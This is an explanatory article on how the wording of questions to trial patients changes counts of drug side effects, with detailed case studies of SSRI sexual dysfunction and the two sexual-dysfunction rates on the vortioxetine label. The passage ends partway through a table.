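# How the way patients are asked changes the count of drug side effects, and the parallel in testing AI models

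## How drug trials ask patients about side effects

A clinical trial has to identify a drug's harms as well as its benefits. Blood tests and physical examinations show some of the harms, but the patient is often the only source of information about nausea, tiredness, low mood or a loss of interest in sex. Trial staff therefore have to ask, and the wording of the question changes the answer a great deal. In a trial in Norway and Sweden, which Landén and colleagues reported in 2005, 6% of patients taking antidepressants mentioned sexual side effects in reply to a general question, while 41% of the same patients reported them when staff then asked about particular sexual symptoms.

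*Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 comparisons of ways to ask patients about side effects, in conditions from migraine to high blood pressure. More specific questions almost always led patients to report more complaints. Some of the studies asked one group of patients an open question and gave another group a list of symptoms. Where the reviewers could calculate a ratio for these studies, the share of patients reporting at least one complaint was 0.12 to 0.64 times as large with the open question as with the list. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how to interpret such differences.

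### Events, reactions and what was there before

Regulators distinguish between medical problems that occur during a trial and those caused by the drug. The common rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and manufacturers. ACRP's *Adverse Event (AE)*, part of a glossary for clinical researchers, gives the current ICH definition of an adverse event as "any unfavourable medical occurrence in a trial participant", whether or not the treatment caused it. Someone who slips on ice and breaks a wrist during an antidepressant trial has had an adverse event.

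An adverse reaction is narrower than an adverse event because a causal link with the drug has to be at least "a reasonable possibility", in the ICH wording that appears in ACRP's *Adverse Drug Reaction (ADR)*. For a new drug, the term covers harm at any dose, since the right dose may still be unknown. For a drug already on sale, the usual definition, which the World Health Organization published in 1972, covers only harm at normal doses (Global Health Network, 2016). The everyday term "side effect" doesn't distinguish events from reactions, and many older papers use it for any complaint.

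A treatment-emergent event was absent before treatment or got worse afterwards. PHUSE, an association of people who work with clinical trial data, takes that definition from an ICH guideline on statistics and warns that other sources define the term somewhat differently. Trials start counting adverse events earlier, when the participant consents to take part, according to EUPATI's *Treatment Emergent Adverse Event [TEAE]*, a glossary page for patients. So a migraine that occurs between consent and the first dose is an adverse event but not a treatment-emergent one.

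Many people have headaches and poor sleep before they take any drug, and the more symptoms staff ask about, the more of these old complaints they will record. To tell old complaints from new ones, staff have to ask the same questions before the first dose and compare the answers. In many studies, it is unclear whether they did. Allen and colleagues could be confident that the counts were of treatment-emergent events in only six of the 26 comparisons that formed part of a drug trial.

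### From waiting to interviewing

Ascertainment is how a study finds out whether an event has happened. In its most passive form, patients report events without being asked. In an American trial of eye drops for glaucoma, for example, staff told participants to call the investigator if they had any adverse experiences, though staff also asked about them at each visit.

The next method is an open question, which names no symptom. Landén and colleagues used questions such as "Have you felt different in any way since you started the new treatment?" A Belgian trial of blood-pressure drugs used "How have you felt since your last visit?", and a British one used "Have the tablets upset you in any way?" The British question also requires patients to judge whether the tablets are to blame, so anyone who blames something else, such as the weather, will answer no.

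A checklist is a fixed list of symptoms that the staff put to every patient, aloud or on paper. Swedish doctors treating gonorrhoea with an antibiotic asked "Have you noticed any of the following reactions" and named several stomach and skin complaints. Checklists vary widely in length. The Belgian trial's checklist had six items, all known effects of the type of drug under test, while Dutch researchers built one with 252 items for people with diabetes. Some designers include a few symptoms that the drug is very unlikely to cause, to gauge how readily people say yes.

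With a rating scale, the patient or the interviewer also grades each symptom. Landén and colleagues used a scale with four grades: none, mild, moderate and severe. In the British blood-pressure trial, patients marked a line that ran from "I never cough" to "I am always coughing". The researchers, rather than the patients, decided how much coughing counted as a side effect, and they counted it when the mark moved up by at least 8 millimetres.

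The most active method is the in-depth interview. In a study of African malaria trials, interviewers spent one to two hours with each person, asked them to recount their time in the trial, and showed them photographs of common shop-bought and traditional medicines. They also followed up on the answers. For example, one interviewer asked "How come you knew amoxycillin?" when a participant could name that antibiotic but not the HIV drugs at home.

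The main division on this scale is between passive ascertainment, which includes unprompted reports and answers to open questions, and active ascertainment, which includes checklists, rating scales and structured interviews. Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues (2019) make the same division in *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials*, but call the two groups "non-systematic" and "systematic". They count an event as systematic if the trial used a specific tool to record its presence or absence for every participant. Under passive ascertainment, a blank in the records could mean that the patient was well or that the subject never came up.

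Papers on drug trials use "spontaneous report" both for what a patient volunteers and for a patient's answer to an open question. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues quote a US regulation that describes non-systematic assessment as "spontaneous reporting" and gives unprompted reports as its example. Yet they note that investigators may gather non-systematic adverse events by asking patients whether they have noticed any symptoms. Several trials in the 2018 review by Allen and colleagues mention "spontaneous reports" without further detail, so readers cannot tell whether anyone asked the patients.

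"Spontaneous reporting" also has a meaning outside trials. Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers can report suspected reactions to a regulator. These reporting schemes are part of pharmacovigilance, the work of detecting and preventing harm from medicines. Pharmacovigilance became systematic in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects (Blackburn, Heaton and colleagues, 2025, *Cumulative Glossary with a Focus on Pharmacovigilance*). By the 1980s manufacturers faced different reporting rules in each country, and an international working group, which first met in 1986, drew up a standard form. Reports come only from people who already suspect the drug, and the regulator seldom knows how many others took it without trouble. Trial staff see every participant at set times and can ask them all the same question, including those on placebo. They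 can therefore calculate the percentage of participants who report a side effect, which a reporting scheme cannot provide on its own.

### Four steps between a symptom and a record

Patients who have a symptom may or may not report it, depending on how they are asked. Survey researchers explain this by the steps involved in answering any question. The respondent has to understand the question, recall the facts, judge what is relevant, and decide to tell. Allen and colleagues take this account from a 1984 work by Tourangeau and think it likely to hold for side effects, though they concede that researchers know little about how it works there.

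Only one of their 33 studies, an earlier one of their own, analysed patients' explanations for what they had left out. *How experiences become data* (Allen, Mushi and colleagues, 2013) accompanied two trials of a malaria drug taken with antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress HIV. In South Africa, 18 otherwise healthy volunteers with HIV spent four days together on a hospital ward. In Tanzania, the researchers followed 80 people who had come to a rural hospital with symptoms of malaria, most of whom also had HIV. The staff asked a general question and then went straight on to a checklist. The researchers then interviewed 27 people who had reported more in answer to the checklist, and later held group discussions with them.

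In South Africa the general question produced 23 adverse events, the checklist 20 more, and the interviews one more. The Tanzanian figures were six, one and none. But the Tanzanian checklist nearly doubled the number of entries in patients' medical histories, from 285 to 530, and the interviews added another 15. Trial staff rated all the extra adverse events as mild and unlikely to come from the drug. Allen and colleagues are wary of relying on these ratings, because judgements about single cases are unreliable and a pattern may appear only when researchers pool many cases. Because the numbers are small and the interviews covered only people whose answers had changed, the results are good evidence of why patients leave things out but poor evidence of how often they do.

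Some patients understood the questions differently from how the interviewers meant them. One South African said "No, I was not sick at all" and then immediately mentioned coughing and flu. Others counted only illnesses that had put them in hospital as "badly sick", so they left out tuberculosis if they had been treated at home. One woman did not mention that she was blind in one eye until somebody asked about it specifically. A Tanzanian patient thought the question about medicines was the doctor's way of hinting that people should stop buying drugs in shops and come in for a test. The wording of a question can accidentally cause such misunderstandings. American psychiatric researchers who opened with a question about "physical or health problems" later suspected that patients had taken it to exclude trouble with mood or thinking.

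Participants most often explained that they had forgotten. They were most likely to forget complaints that were minor, came and went, or had already cleared up. One Tanzanian participant forgot about taking a painkiller for toothache once the pain stopped, but said it was impossible to forget the antiretrovirals because life depended on them. Participants in both countries said the checklist's detail helped them remember.

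Participants also left out things they remembered but thought irrelevant. Tanzanian patients often told the doctor only their main problem and assumed that treating it would take care of the rest. If they thought an ache came from hard work rather than malaria, they might not mention it unless the doctor asked. On the South African ward, someone who woke up feeling unwell would ask whether the others felt it too and, if nobody did, decide "Ah maybe it's me." Another participant worried that reporting tiredness after the tablet would give the researchers "the wrong impression" of the drug. Two people mentioned past sexual dysfunction and poor memory only in the interview, because they thought these had nothing to do with the trial and that nobody could treat them. Several South Africans thought a blood test was at least as informative as anything they could say.

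This filtering undermines the definition of an adverse event, which is supposed to include any unfavourable occurrence, whatever its cause. Statisticians are meant to assess cause later by comparing whole groups, but these participants were judging the cause of each symptom themselves before anything was recorded.

Some people understood what the staff wanted to know but kept quiet. Participants in South Africa feared that the researchers would drop them from the trial. Three gave second-hand accounts of others who, for that reason, had hidden their use of laxatives, missed doses of antiretrovirals or a stomach illness, but in the group discussions participants only denied hiding anything. In Tanzania, participants feared breaking the hospital's rules. One said "the truth remains within me," explaining that someone with HIV who had dug up neem root to treat a fever, against the doctors' advice,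 would have to lie about it.

A checklist helps patients a lot with remembering side effects and judging which ones are worth mentioning. It does much less to ease their fear, and Allen and colleagues doubt that checklists alone will ever overcome it.

### What the users of each method say for it

Researchers who prefer open questions argue that such questions do not lead the patient. Someone who hears the word "dizziness" may start to wonder whether they have it, and expectation can produce false reports or even the symptom itself (the nocebo effect). Open questions can also pick up side effects that the designers of a checklist did not think of, and they are quick to ask. Some of the doctors on the African trials suspected that they missed little of importance by asking this way. One asked how severe or important a headache could be if patients chose not to mention it. Another feared that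 pressing patients for symptoms would generate "a lot of irrelevant grade 1 stuff" (grade 1 is the mildest).

Those who use checklists reply that patients can have symptoms they don't mention, because they forget them, don't recognise them as symptoms, or are too embarrassed to raise them. A stoical patient and a talkative one will answer an open question very differently even if they feel the same, and the American psychiatric researchers expected temperament to affect checklist answers less. Mild symptoms can also matter. The same group of African trial doctors worried that minor illness, if nobody asked about it, might lead patients to skip doses, which in malaria helps drug resistance spread.

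Rating scales appeal to researchers who want to track whether a symptom that many people already have, such as a cough, gets worse. Interviews can reveal why a patient did not report a symptom, but they take one or two hours per patient, which would be impractical in most large trials.

Since an open question and a checklist fail in different ways, a trial can use both, starting with the open question so that the checklist does not suggest answers to it. For drugs with a well-known record, the African trial doctors suggested detailed questions about the known risks and a general question for everything else. It is harder to decide how long the checklist should be. When American researchers tried a 24-question review of the body's systems on children taking psychiatric drugs, 80% of the parents found it "just right", while 70% of the clinicians found it too detailed and 74% thought it took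 too long. The parents' approval may be overstated, because some of them were paid to take part, and those parents were more satisfied than the rest.

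## Sexual side effects of SSRI antidepressants

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as fluoxetine (Prozac), paroxetine and citalopram, are the most commonly prescribed antidepressants. They increase the amount of serotonin available in the brain, and serotonin tends to inhibit sexual function. People who take an SSRI may lose interest in sex, take much longer to reach orgasm or become unable to reach it (anorgasmia), and some have trouble with erections or lubrication. Estimates of how many people have these problems range from 2% to almost 90%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers asked about them.

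### Low rates before approval, high rates after

A drug's official product information gives the rates of side effects found in the clinical trials its manufacturer ran before the drug went on sale. *Incidence of Sexual Side Effects in Refractory Depression* (Landén, Högberg and Thase, 2005) quotes these rates for two SSRIs from a 2002 American compendium. Staff in the trials had relied on open questions. In the citalopram trials, 1.3% of women had decreased desire and 1.1% had anorgasmia, while 6.1% of men had decreased desire and 3.8% had abnormal ejaculation. In the paroxetine trials, 2% of women had anorgasmia, 13% of men had delayed ejaculation, and 3% of both sexes had decreased desire.

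Once the drugs were in wide use, these figures looked much too low. Some later estimates were about ten times as high. Landén and colleagues write that the true incidence is "several orders of magnitude higher", but this cannot be literally right, since multiplying a rate of 6.1% by just 20 would put it above 100%.

One of them came from Spain, where a working group of psychiatrists interviewed 1,022 outpatients between 1995 and 2000. All were taking antidepressants and had had normal sexual function before. The interviewers used a questionnaire on desire, orgasm, ejaculation, erection and general satisfaction. Montejo, Llorca and colleagues (2001), in *Incidence of sexual dysfunction associated with antidepressant agents*, report that 59.1% of the patients had some sexual dysfunction. The rates differed greatly between drugs:

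| Drug | Patients | Share with sexual dysfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram (SSRI) | 66 | 72.7% |
| Paroxetine (SSRI) | 208 | 70.7% |
| Venlafaxine (acts on serotonin and noradrenaline) | 55 | 67.3% |
| Sertraline (SSRI) | 159 | 62.9% |
| Fluvoxamine (SSRI) | 77 | 62.3% |
| Fluoxetine (SSRI) | 279 | 57.7% |
| Mirtazapine (not an SSRI) | 49 | 24.4% |
| Nefazodone (not an SSRI) | 50 | 8% |
| Amineptine (not an SSRI) | 29 | 6.9% |
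| Moclobemide (not an SSRI) | 26 | 3.9% |

The published counts contain a mistake. These ten drugs account for 998 patients and 560 cases, which leaves 44 cases for the other 24 patients. The error is too small to explain the gap between 73% and 4%.

The questionnaire does not explain the whole difference between the Spanish rates and the early ones. Montejo, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency of Sexual Dysfunction in Patients Treated with Desvenlafaxine*, point out that pre-approval trials are usually short, are designed to test whether the drug works, and may include people who are not sexually active. Those people have few sexual side effects to report, however carefully the staff ask. The Spanish researchers had chosen people with normal sexual function, who had more function to lose.

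To isolate the effect of the question, researchers have to compare what the same patients volunteer with what they report when asked. Landén and colleagues cite two large studies that did so. Among 344 patients on SSRIs, 14% volunteered that they had a sexual problem and 58% reported one in an explicit interview. In a French study of 4,557 depressed patients, the figures were 35% and 69%. The rates when patients were asked were fairly close, but the volunteered rate was two and a half times as high in the French study.

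### The same 119 patients, asked twice

Landén and colleagues used their own data from a trial designed to test whether adding a second drug, buspirone, would help people whose depression had not responded to an SSRI. Buspirone did no better than placebo. Bristol-Myers Squibb sponsored the trial and employed one of the three authors. The 82 women and 37 men had taken citalopram or paroxetine for at least four weeks, and typically for about 140 days. The comparison uses their answers from the start of the trial, before anyone took buspirone or placebo.

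After the open question, staff went through the UKU Side Effect Rating Scale, a structured interview about the side effects of psychiatric drugs. Its sexual items covered desire, orgasm and, for men, ejaculation. Every man with an ejaculation problem also had an orgasm problem, so the researchers merged the two items.

Seven patients (6%) mentioned a sexual side effect in reply to the open question, and 49 (41%) reported one on the scale. Landén and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. On the scale, 49 patients reported a problem and 70 did not, so the odds were 0.7. For the open question, the odds were 7 to 112, or about 0.06. Dividing the larger odds by the smaller gives 11, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 26. Seven times as many patients reported a problem on the scale, not 11 times as many.

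The interval also matches a calculation for two separate groups of patients, although the same patients answered both times. A paired calculation would need the number of patients who changed their answer, which the paper doesn't give. But with 49 reports against 7, the direction of the result is hardly in doubt.

A higher percentage of men than women reported sexual problems by either method. In reply to the open question, 5 men (14%) and 2 women (2%) mentioned one, and on the scale 20 men (54%) and 29 women (35%) did. Allen and colleagues describe the scale results as higher for women, which is true of the number of people but not of the percentages. Men were more than five times as likely as women to report a problem in reply to the open question, but about one and a half times as likely on the scale. The open question may therefore distort a comparison between groups as well as lower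 the total, though seven people are too few to measure the distortion. Landén and colleagues suspect that SSRIs do affect men more, because women report more sexual dysfunction in the general population.

Some of the sexual problems that patients mentioned only when staff asked about them were severe. The paper cross-tabulates every patient's grades for desire and orgasm. Of the 49 patients, 15 had nothing worse than a mild rating. The other 34, or 29% of all the patients in the study, had at least one moderate or severe rating, and 12 of them had a severe one. Only seven patients had reported a problem in answer to the open question, so at least five of those with a severe problem had not mentioned it until staff asked.

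A grade describes how strong a symptom is, but a patient may have a strong symptom without minding it much. In the 2001 Spanish study, about 40% of patients tolerated their sexual dysfunction poorly.

### The drug, the illness or the question

The SSRI didn't necessarily cause all the complaints counted in the 41%. Every patient was taking one, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Depression itself often reduces interest in sex, and these patients were still depressed because the drug had not worked. The 41% is also a poor guide to SSRI users in general, because people whose depression lifts may recover some of their desire, and people who had already quit an SSRI over its side effects would not have been in the study.

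The two methods also measured different things. The open question was about feeling different since the treatment began, whereas the scale was about whether a symptom was present. Someone whose desire had been low for years could truthfully answer no to the open question and yes to the scale. Allen and colleagues list this study among the few that recorded treatment-emergent events, but nobody had assessed the patients' sexual function before they started the SSRI. Some of the 42 additional reports may therefore concern problems that began before treatment, which should not be counted in response to a question about change.

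Landén and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but still attribute the bulk of the problems to the drugs, mainly because patients with sexual dysfunction were no more severely depressed than the others. The same reasoning could rule out the drugs, since these patients were not on higher doses and didn't have more of the drug in their blood. The researchers suggest that virtually everyone had enough of the drug in their system to cause the effect, but perhaps everyone was also depressed enough to have it. The only link they found was a weak correlation (0.19, where 1 would be perfect) with the length of the current depressive episode, which if anything points to the illness.

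They also compared patients whose depression lifted over the next four weeks with patients who stayed depressed, but the published numbers conflict. Among the 60 patients who added only a placebo to their SSRI, sexual dysfunction fell from 20 to 14 according to one passage and rose from 16 to 20 according to another.

Better evidence comes from trials in which some patients took no SSRI. Ferraz, Kuyunga and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dysfunction associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in adults with depression*, reviewed 13 randomised trials and could pool results from six. Orgasm problems were 3.28 times as common with an SSRI as without (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 4.60). Decreased desire was 1.40 times as common, but the interval (0.92 to 2.12) is consistent with no difference. One would expect roughly this pattern if depression already lowers desire in both groups.

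In the Scandinavian data, 49 patients reported a problem on the scale, and 18 of them had only decreased desire. The other 31 had an orgasm problem, over four times as many as mentioned any sexual side effect in reply to the open question. If the pooled ratio also held for these patients, the drug would be responsible for about 70% of the orgasm problems, or roughly 20 people. This estimate is rough because the pooled trials enrolled people who were just starting treatment.

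Two other comparisons also suggest that SSRIs cause most of the sexual problems patients report when asked. Montejo and colleagues cite studies in which more than 80% of healthy volunteers had sexual dysfunction after at least eight weeks on an SSRI, even though they did not have depression. In the 2001 Spanish study, interviewers asked patients on nefazodone and moclobemide the same questions as the other patients, and fewer than one in ten had a problem. If the questionnaire or the illness produced most of the reports, those patients should have reported far more problems. But the groups were small, the doctors had chosen each patient's drug, and everyone knew which drug it was.

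Studies without random assignment are especially unreliable for ranking SSRIs. In the Scandinavian trial, 44% of patients on citalopram and 36% of those on paroxetine reported a problem on the scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Landén and colleagues cite an earlier study of 235 patients that found rates of 28.9% for citalopram and 75.5% for paroxetine. They suggest doctors may have steered patients with existing sexual problems towards citalopram. One double-blind trial measured how long men with premature ejaculation took to ejaculate, rather than asking them to judge their side effects, and paroxetine caused a considerably longer delay than citalopram.

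The review article *Reduced Treatment-Emergent Sexual Dysfunction as a Potential Target* describes an ideal study as one that randomly assigns patients to a drug or placebo, keeps the assignment secret, and assesses sexual function before the first dose. It also cites two international studies that allowed for problems patients had before treatment, in which 27% to 65% of women and 26% to 57% of men developed new difficulties or got worse early in treatment with an SSRI or a related drug. Even with that adjustment, the rates are far above the early estimates.

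Landén and colleagues want pre-approval trials to include direct questions about sex. They worry that such questions could influence patients' later answers to open ones, so they propose holding the detailed interview only at the last visit. That would keep the earlier open answers unaffected, but the trial would have no baseline measurement, which their own study also lacked.

### Cases that a questionnaire missed

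Naming the symptom doesn't guarantee that patients will report it. *Anorgasmia from Clomipramine in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Monteiro, Noshirvani and colleagues, 1987) describes a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of clomipramine, an older antidepressant that also acts strongly on serotonin. The trial included 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 33 of whom had previously had normal orgasms. Of those 33, nearly all of the 24 who took clomipramine partly or completely lost the ability to reach orgasm, compared with none of the nine on placebo. The problem showed little sign of easing over the five months of treatment.

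Patients could mention a sexual problem unprompted, report it on a questionnaire about physical symptoms that included sexual items, or describe it in a structured interview. Allen and colleagues report that, of ten patients on clomipramine who reported no sexual problem on the questionnaire, three mentioned one unprompted and the interview identified eight. Overall, the questionnaire missed 36% of the people with sexual side effects identified by the interview. These people were concerned about the problem, and some were secretly taking less of the drug to relieve it. Secret dose-cutting also distorts a trial's measurement of benefit, because the researchers think the patient is taking the full dose.

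A method's sensitivity is the share of affected people it identifies. The questionnaire's sensitivity was 64% when measured against the interview, and the open question in the Scandinavian trial had a sensitivity of at most 14% when measured against the UKU scale. Both figures depend on the more thorough method being correct, and no laboratory test can confirm a loss of desire.

In the clomipramine trial, nobody on placebo reported a symptom by any method, which offers some reassurance that the interviewers weren't simply leading people to report symptoms they didn't have. But the placebo group had only nine people. Even if a quarter of all patients on placebo would report a problem, a group of nine would produce no cases about one time in thirteen.

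Other researchers have recorded more side effects with a questionnaire than with an interview. In a study of a blood-pressure drug that Landén and colleagues cite, 10% of patients reported sexual side effects spontaneously, 26% in a systematic interview, and 47% on a questionnaire completed in private. Privacy may help people who are embarrassed, while an interviewer can clear up misunderstandings. Embarrassment is the usual explanation for why patients don't mention sexual problems, but the American psychiatric researchers who tested a general question about "physical or health problems" did not find sexual complaints especially under-reported.

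### Why the volunteered rate changes

The Spanish researchers' questionnaire can be used to track both prompted and unprompted reports over time. In the current version, the interviewer asks whether the patient has noticed any change in sexual function since starting treatment, and records whether the patient had already raised the matter unprompted. The interviewer then asks four questions about particular problems, each graded from none to severe, and a last one about how well the patient tolerates them. The worst tolerance grade means that the patient has considered stopping the drug or that the problem is seriously harming the patient's relationship.

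Montejo and colleagues (2019) report that the share of patients who volunteered a problem was 14% in 1997, 20% in 2001 and up to 44% in 2019. The rate on full questioning hardly changed between the first two studies (58% and 59%). Volunteered reports probably rose because more patients had heard of the side effect and more doctors were willing to discuss it. Someone who saw only those reports might have concluded that the drugs were becoming more harmful.

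The choice of patients may explain part of the later rise. The 2019 study had only 72 patients, and 45 of them were in it because an earlier antidepressant had impaired their sexual function. A doctor had already identified the problem in these people, so they probably found it easier to mention.

Researchers are also imprecise about how often patients report sexual problems without being asked. *Switching to Vortioxetine in Patients with Poorly Tolerated Antidepressant-Related Sexual Dysfunction* (Montejo, Sánchez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) gives the rate as 15–30% in the abstract, around 15–20% in the introduction and 14–40% slightly later. It is not always clear whether such a figure is a share of all patients or only of those with a problem. In the study of 344 patients, 58% had a problem and 14% volunteered one, so about a quarter of those with a problem volunteered it.

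The Turkish study *Antidepressant-associated sexual dysfunction in outpatients* (Safak, Inal Azizoglu and colleagues, 2025) used the Spanish questionnaire with 291 women and 161 men at four hospitals. Without being asked, 34.5% of women and 42.5% of men reported sexual problems. When staff asked whether their sexual activity had changed since treatment began, 56.9% of women and 60.9% of men said yes. On the full set of questions, 88.7% of women and 84.5% of men had at least some dysfunction.

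There are reasons to doubt the last increase. At least 131 of the 452 patients scored as having a sexual problem even though they hadn't reported any change since starting treatment. Some may have overlooked a gradual change, but others may have had the problem before they took the drug. The threshold was also low, because a single point on a 15-point scale counted as mild dysfunction. Under the Spanish researchers' 2024 rules, a single point for a slight loss of desire doesn't count. If only moderate and severe dysfunction is counted, the Turkish rate falls from 87% to 62%, close to the 58% of patients who reported a change.

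These patients had volunteered for a study of sexual function and all of them were taking an antidepressant, so the study cannot show how often the drugs cause sexual problems. It does show that different ways of "asking directly" can produce quite different rates. A single question about sexual activity added about 20 percentage points to the rate patients reported without being asked, and the detailed items added nearly 30 more.

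### After patients stop taking the drug

Some people report that their sexual function doesn't return to normal when they stop taking an SSRI. Trials seldom follow patients long enough to detect this. Healy and Mangin (2024), in *Post-SSRI sexual dysfunction*, describe why doctors may not hear about it either. A former patient has to connect the problem with a drug they no longer take, and may blame ageing instead. Some who do make the connection face ridicule or disbelief from their doctors and never raise it again. In a study of 239 former antidepressant users, only 12% said anyone had counselled them about possible sexual side effects during treatment.

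Standard questionnaires can miss this condition. Healy and Mangin regard genital numbness as one of its typical signs, but two widely used scales of sexual function have no question about genital sensation. Patients may not mention changes in sensation until someone asks. Men may describe the problem as erectile dysfunction, and women as a loss of libido.

Estimates of how common the condition is differ more than a hundredfold. In one survey, 52.6% of 76 former users had persisting sexual dysfunction. They were recruited partly through online advertisements and flyers, and people with a problem were probably more likely to answer the advertisements. Other researchers searched 19 years of medical records for men who had received erection drugs after stopping an antidepressant, and estimated the risk of irreversible dysfunction at 0.46%. That search could count only men who had sought help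 and received a prescription. Healy and Mangin conclude that the true incidence is unknown.

Regulators have nevertheless begun to warn that sexual side effects may persist. According to Healy and Mangin, the American product information for fluoxetine has mentioned this possibility since 2011. The European Medicines Agency recommended warnings for SSRIs and related drugs in 2019. Health Canada also recommended them, and Australia's regulator announced similar ones in 2024. Healy had petitioned for the European and Canadian changes, so he took part in the debate he describes. A warning about how long a side effect may last does not correct a low estimate of how often it occurs. However, the label of vortioxetine, a newer antidepressant, gives both the rate patients reported unprompted and the rate found by direct questioning.

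## Two counts of one side effect on the vortioxetine label

Like an SSRI, vortioxetine (sold in the United States as Trintellix) blocks serotonin reuptake, but it also acts directly on several serotonin receptors. These direct actions might protect sexual function, and in male rats the drug impaired sexual performance much less than an SSRI did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013. Zhang, Mathis and colleagues (2014) summarise the agency's review in *The US Food and Drug Administration's Perspective on the New Antidepressant Vortioxetine* and list a "detailed sexual dysfunction evaluation" among the label's new features.

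The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Trintellix, revised in August 2023, gives two counts of sexual side effects from the drug's clinical trials, one based on what patients volunteered and the other on a questionnaire. According to the label, patients underreport these side effects, partly because they and their doctors may be reluctant to discuss them, so the trials used a questionnaire. Under the label's warnings, doctors should ask about sexual function before prescribing the drug and ask specifically about changes during treatment.

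### What patients volunteered

In depression trials that lasted six to eight weeks, 3% of men taking 5 mg of vortioxetine a day reported a sexual side effect without being asked. The rate was 4% at 10 and 15 mg and 5% at 20 mg, compared with 2% on placebo. Among women, it was 2% at 20 mg, 1% at 10 mg, and less than 1% at the other doses and on placebo.

The manufacturer calculated these rates by adding together several kinds of complaint. Trial staff record each adverse event under a standard term, such as "libido decreased" or "ejaculation delayed", and few patients volunteered any one of these. The label's main table lists only side effects that at least 2% of patients had at some dose and that were at least two percentage points more common than on placebo. It includes itching, at 3%, but no sexual side effects.

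### The scale and its threshold

The second count comes from seven placebo-controlled trials that used a questionnaire for people taking psychiatric drugs. McGahuey, Gelenberg and colleagues, who designed it and described it in *The Arizona Sexual Experience Scale (ASEX)* (2000), wanted patients to be able to complete it every week in under five minutes, without the explicit questions that might put people off longer questionnaires. Its five questions cover strength of sex drive, ease of arousal, erection or lubrication, ease of reaching orgasm, and satisfaction from orgasm. Patients answer for the past week, whether or not they have a partner. Each answer scores from 1 to 6, so the total runs from 5 to 30, and higher scores mean worse sexual function. For sex drive, for example, 1 means "extremely strong" and 6 means "no sex drive".

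Patients count as having sexual dysfunction if they meet any of these conditions:

- a total score of 19 or more
- a score of 5 or more on any question
- a score of 4 or more on at least three questions

The condition about the total is redundant, because someone with no score above 4 and at most two scores of 4 can reach only 17. Patients therefore cross the threshold by giving either one answer in the two worst grades (such as "very weak" or "no sex drive") or three answers in the worse half of the scale.

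A patient who scores 4 on two questions and 3 on the others has normal function by this definition, but becomes a case if one of the 3s turns into a 4. Someone whose sex drive falls two grades, from "extremely strong" to "somewhat strong", doesn't count as a case, even though the drop is larger.

McGahuey and colleagues tested the scale on 58 psychiatric patients, nearly all of whom took antidepressants, and on 38 university and hospital staff, out of 107 who received the questionnaire. They judged who had a sexual problem by what people said about themselves, and the clinicians who interviewed patients agreed with the patients every time. Measured against these self-reports, the scale had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 90%. The study therefore shows that five short questions give much the same answer as asking people outright whether they have a sexual problem, but it can't show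 that the people were right.

The scale also doesn't identify the cause of a problem. None of the questions mentions a drug, so researchers have to work out how many of the problems the drug caused by comparing groups.

### Subtracting the placebo rate

Patients were randomly assigned to the drug or placebo, and both groups had the same illness and answered the same questions. The placebo rate is an estimate of how many people on the drug would have reported a problem anyway, so subtracting it from the drug rate gives an estimate of the drug's effect. The table shows this difference in brackets, in percentage points. For women's volunteered reports, the label's "under 1%" is too imprecise for this calculation.

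| Daily dose | Men, volunteered | Men, ASEX | Women, volunteered | Women, ASEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 2% | 14% | under 1% | 20% |
| 5 mg | 3% (+1) | 16% (+2) | under 1% | 22% (+2) |
| 10 mg | 4% (+2) | 20% (+6) | 1% | 23% (+3) |
| 15 mg | 4% (+2) | 19% (+5) | under 1% | 33% (+13) |
| 20 mg | 5% (+3) | 29% (+15) | 2% | 34% (+14) |

The drug appears to cause a sexual problem in 3 out of 100 men taking 20 mg, based on volunteered reports, and in 15 out of 100, based on the scale. The label recommends this dose for patients who tolerate it, after starting at 10 mg.

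At 5 mg, the two methods give very different totals but nearly the same excess over placebo. The scale recorded problems in 16% of men, 2 points more than on placebo, while volunteered reports recorded them in 3%, 1 point more than on placebo. Almost all the additional problems that the scale found at this dose also occurred on placebo. Even at 20 mg, placebo accounts for nearly half of the men's 29%, so quoting 29% as the drug's side-effect rate would roughly double its apparent effect.

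The scale raised the rates on drug and placebo by similar proportions. Among men, the rate measured with the scale was about six times the volunteered rate at 20 mg, and seven times on placebo. The difference between drug and placebo therefore grew in percentage points, but the ratio of drug to placebo did not rise.

The two methods also give opposite results for which sex has more problems. Men volunteered problems more often than women at every dose, but on the scale women had higher rates than men at every dose and on placebo. In the Scandinavian trial, men had the higher rate with both methods.

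### Two different groups of patients

The volunteered rates cover everyone in the trials, while the scale results cover only patients who had normal sexual function before the first dose, about a third of the total according to the label. Jacobsen, Mahableshwarkar and colleagues (2015), in *Treatment-emergent sexual dysfunction in randomized trials of vortioxetine for major depressive disorder*, pooled the same seven trials and found that 1,115 of 3,829 treated patients started with normal function and could become new cases. Most of the others already had sexual dysfunction, so they could still volunteer a complaint but could not count as new cases on the scale.

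So the 5% and the 29% are shares of different groups, and dividing one by the other doesn't give the proportion of affected men who spoke up. But the difference between the groups can't explain the whole gap. At 20 mg, both counts evidently started from the same 455 patients, including 143 men. Seven of those men volunteered a problem, while the scale identified 17 cases among the 59 men who had normal function at the start and long enough follow-up. At least ten of those 17 men therefore hadn't volunteered a problem. By the same reasoning, the scale identified at least 18 women who hadn't volunteered one.

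These numbers are small for estimating a drug's effect. At the placebo rate, about eight of the 59 men would have become cases anyway, so the 15-point excess amounts to roughly nine men.

### The manufacturers' pooled analysis

Takeda and Lundbeck, the companies behind vortioxetine, paid for the pooled analysis. They employed five of its six authors, and the sixth had received fees from both. The paper's main results differ considerably from the label's because Jacobsen and colleagues counted anyone who crossed the ASEX threshold at any visit after treatment began, while the label's count required two visits in a row over the threshold. The paper reports the stricter count as a secondary analysis, with group sizes that exactly match the label's.

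| Group | Any visit | Excess over placebo | Two visits in a row | Excess over placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 32.0% | – | 16.5% | – |
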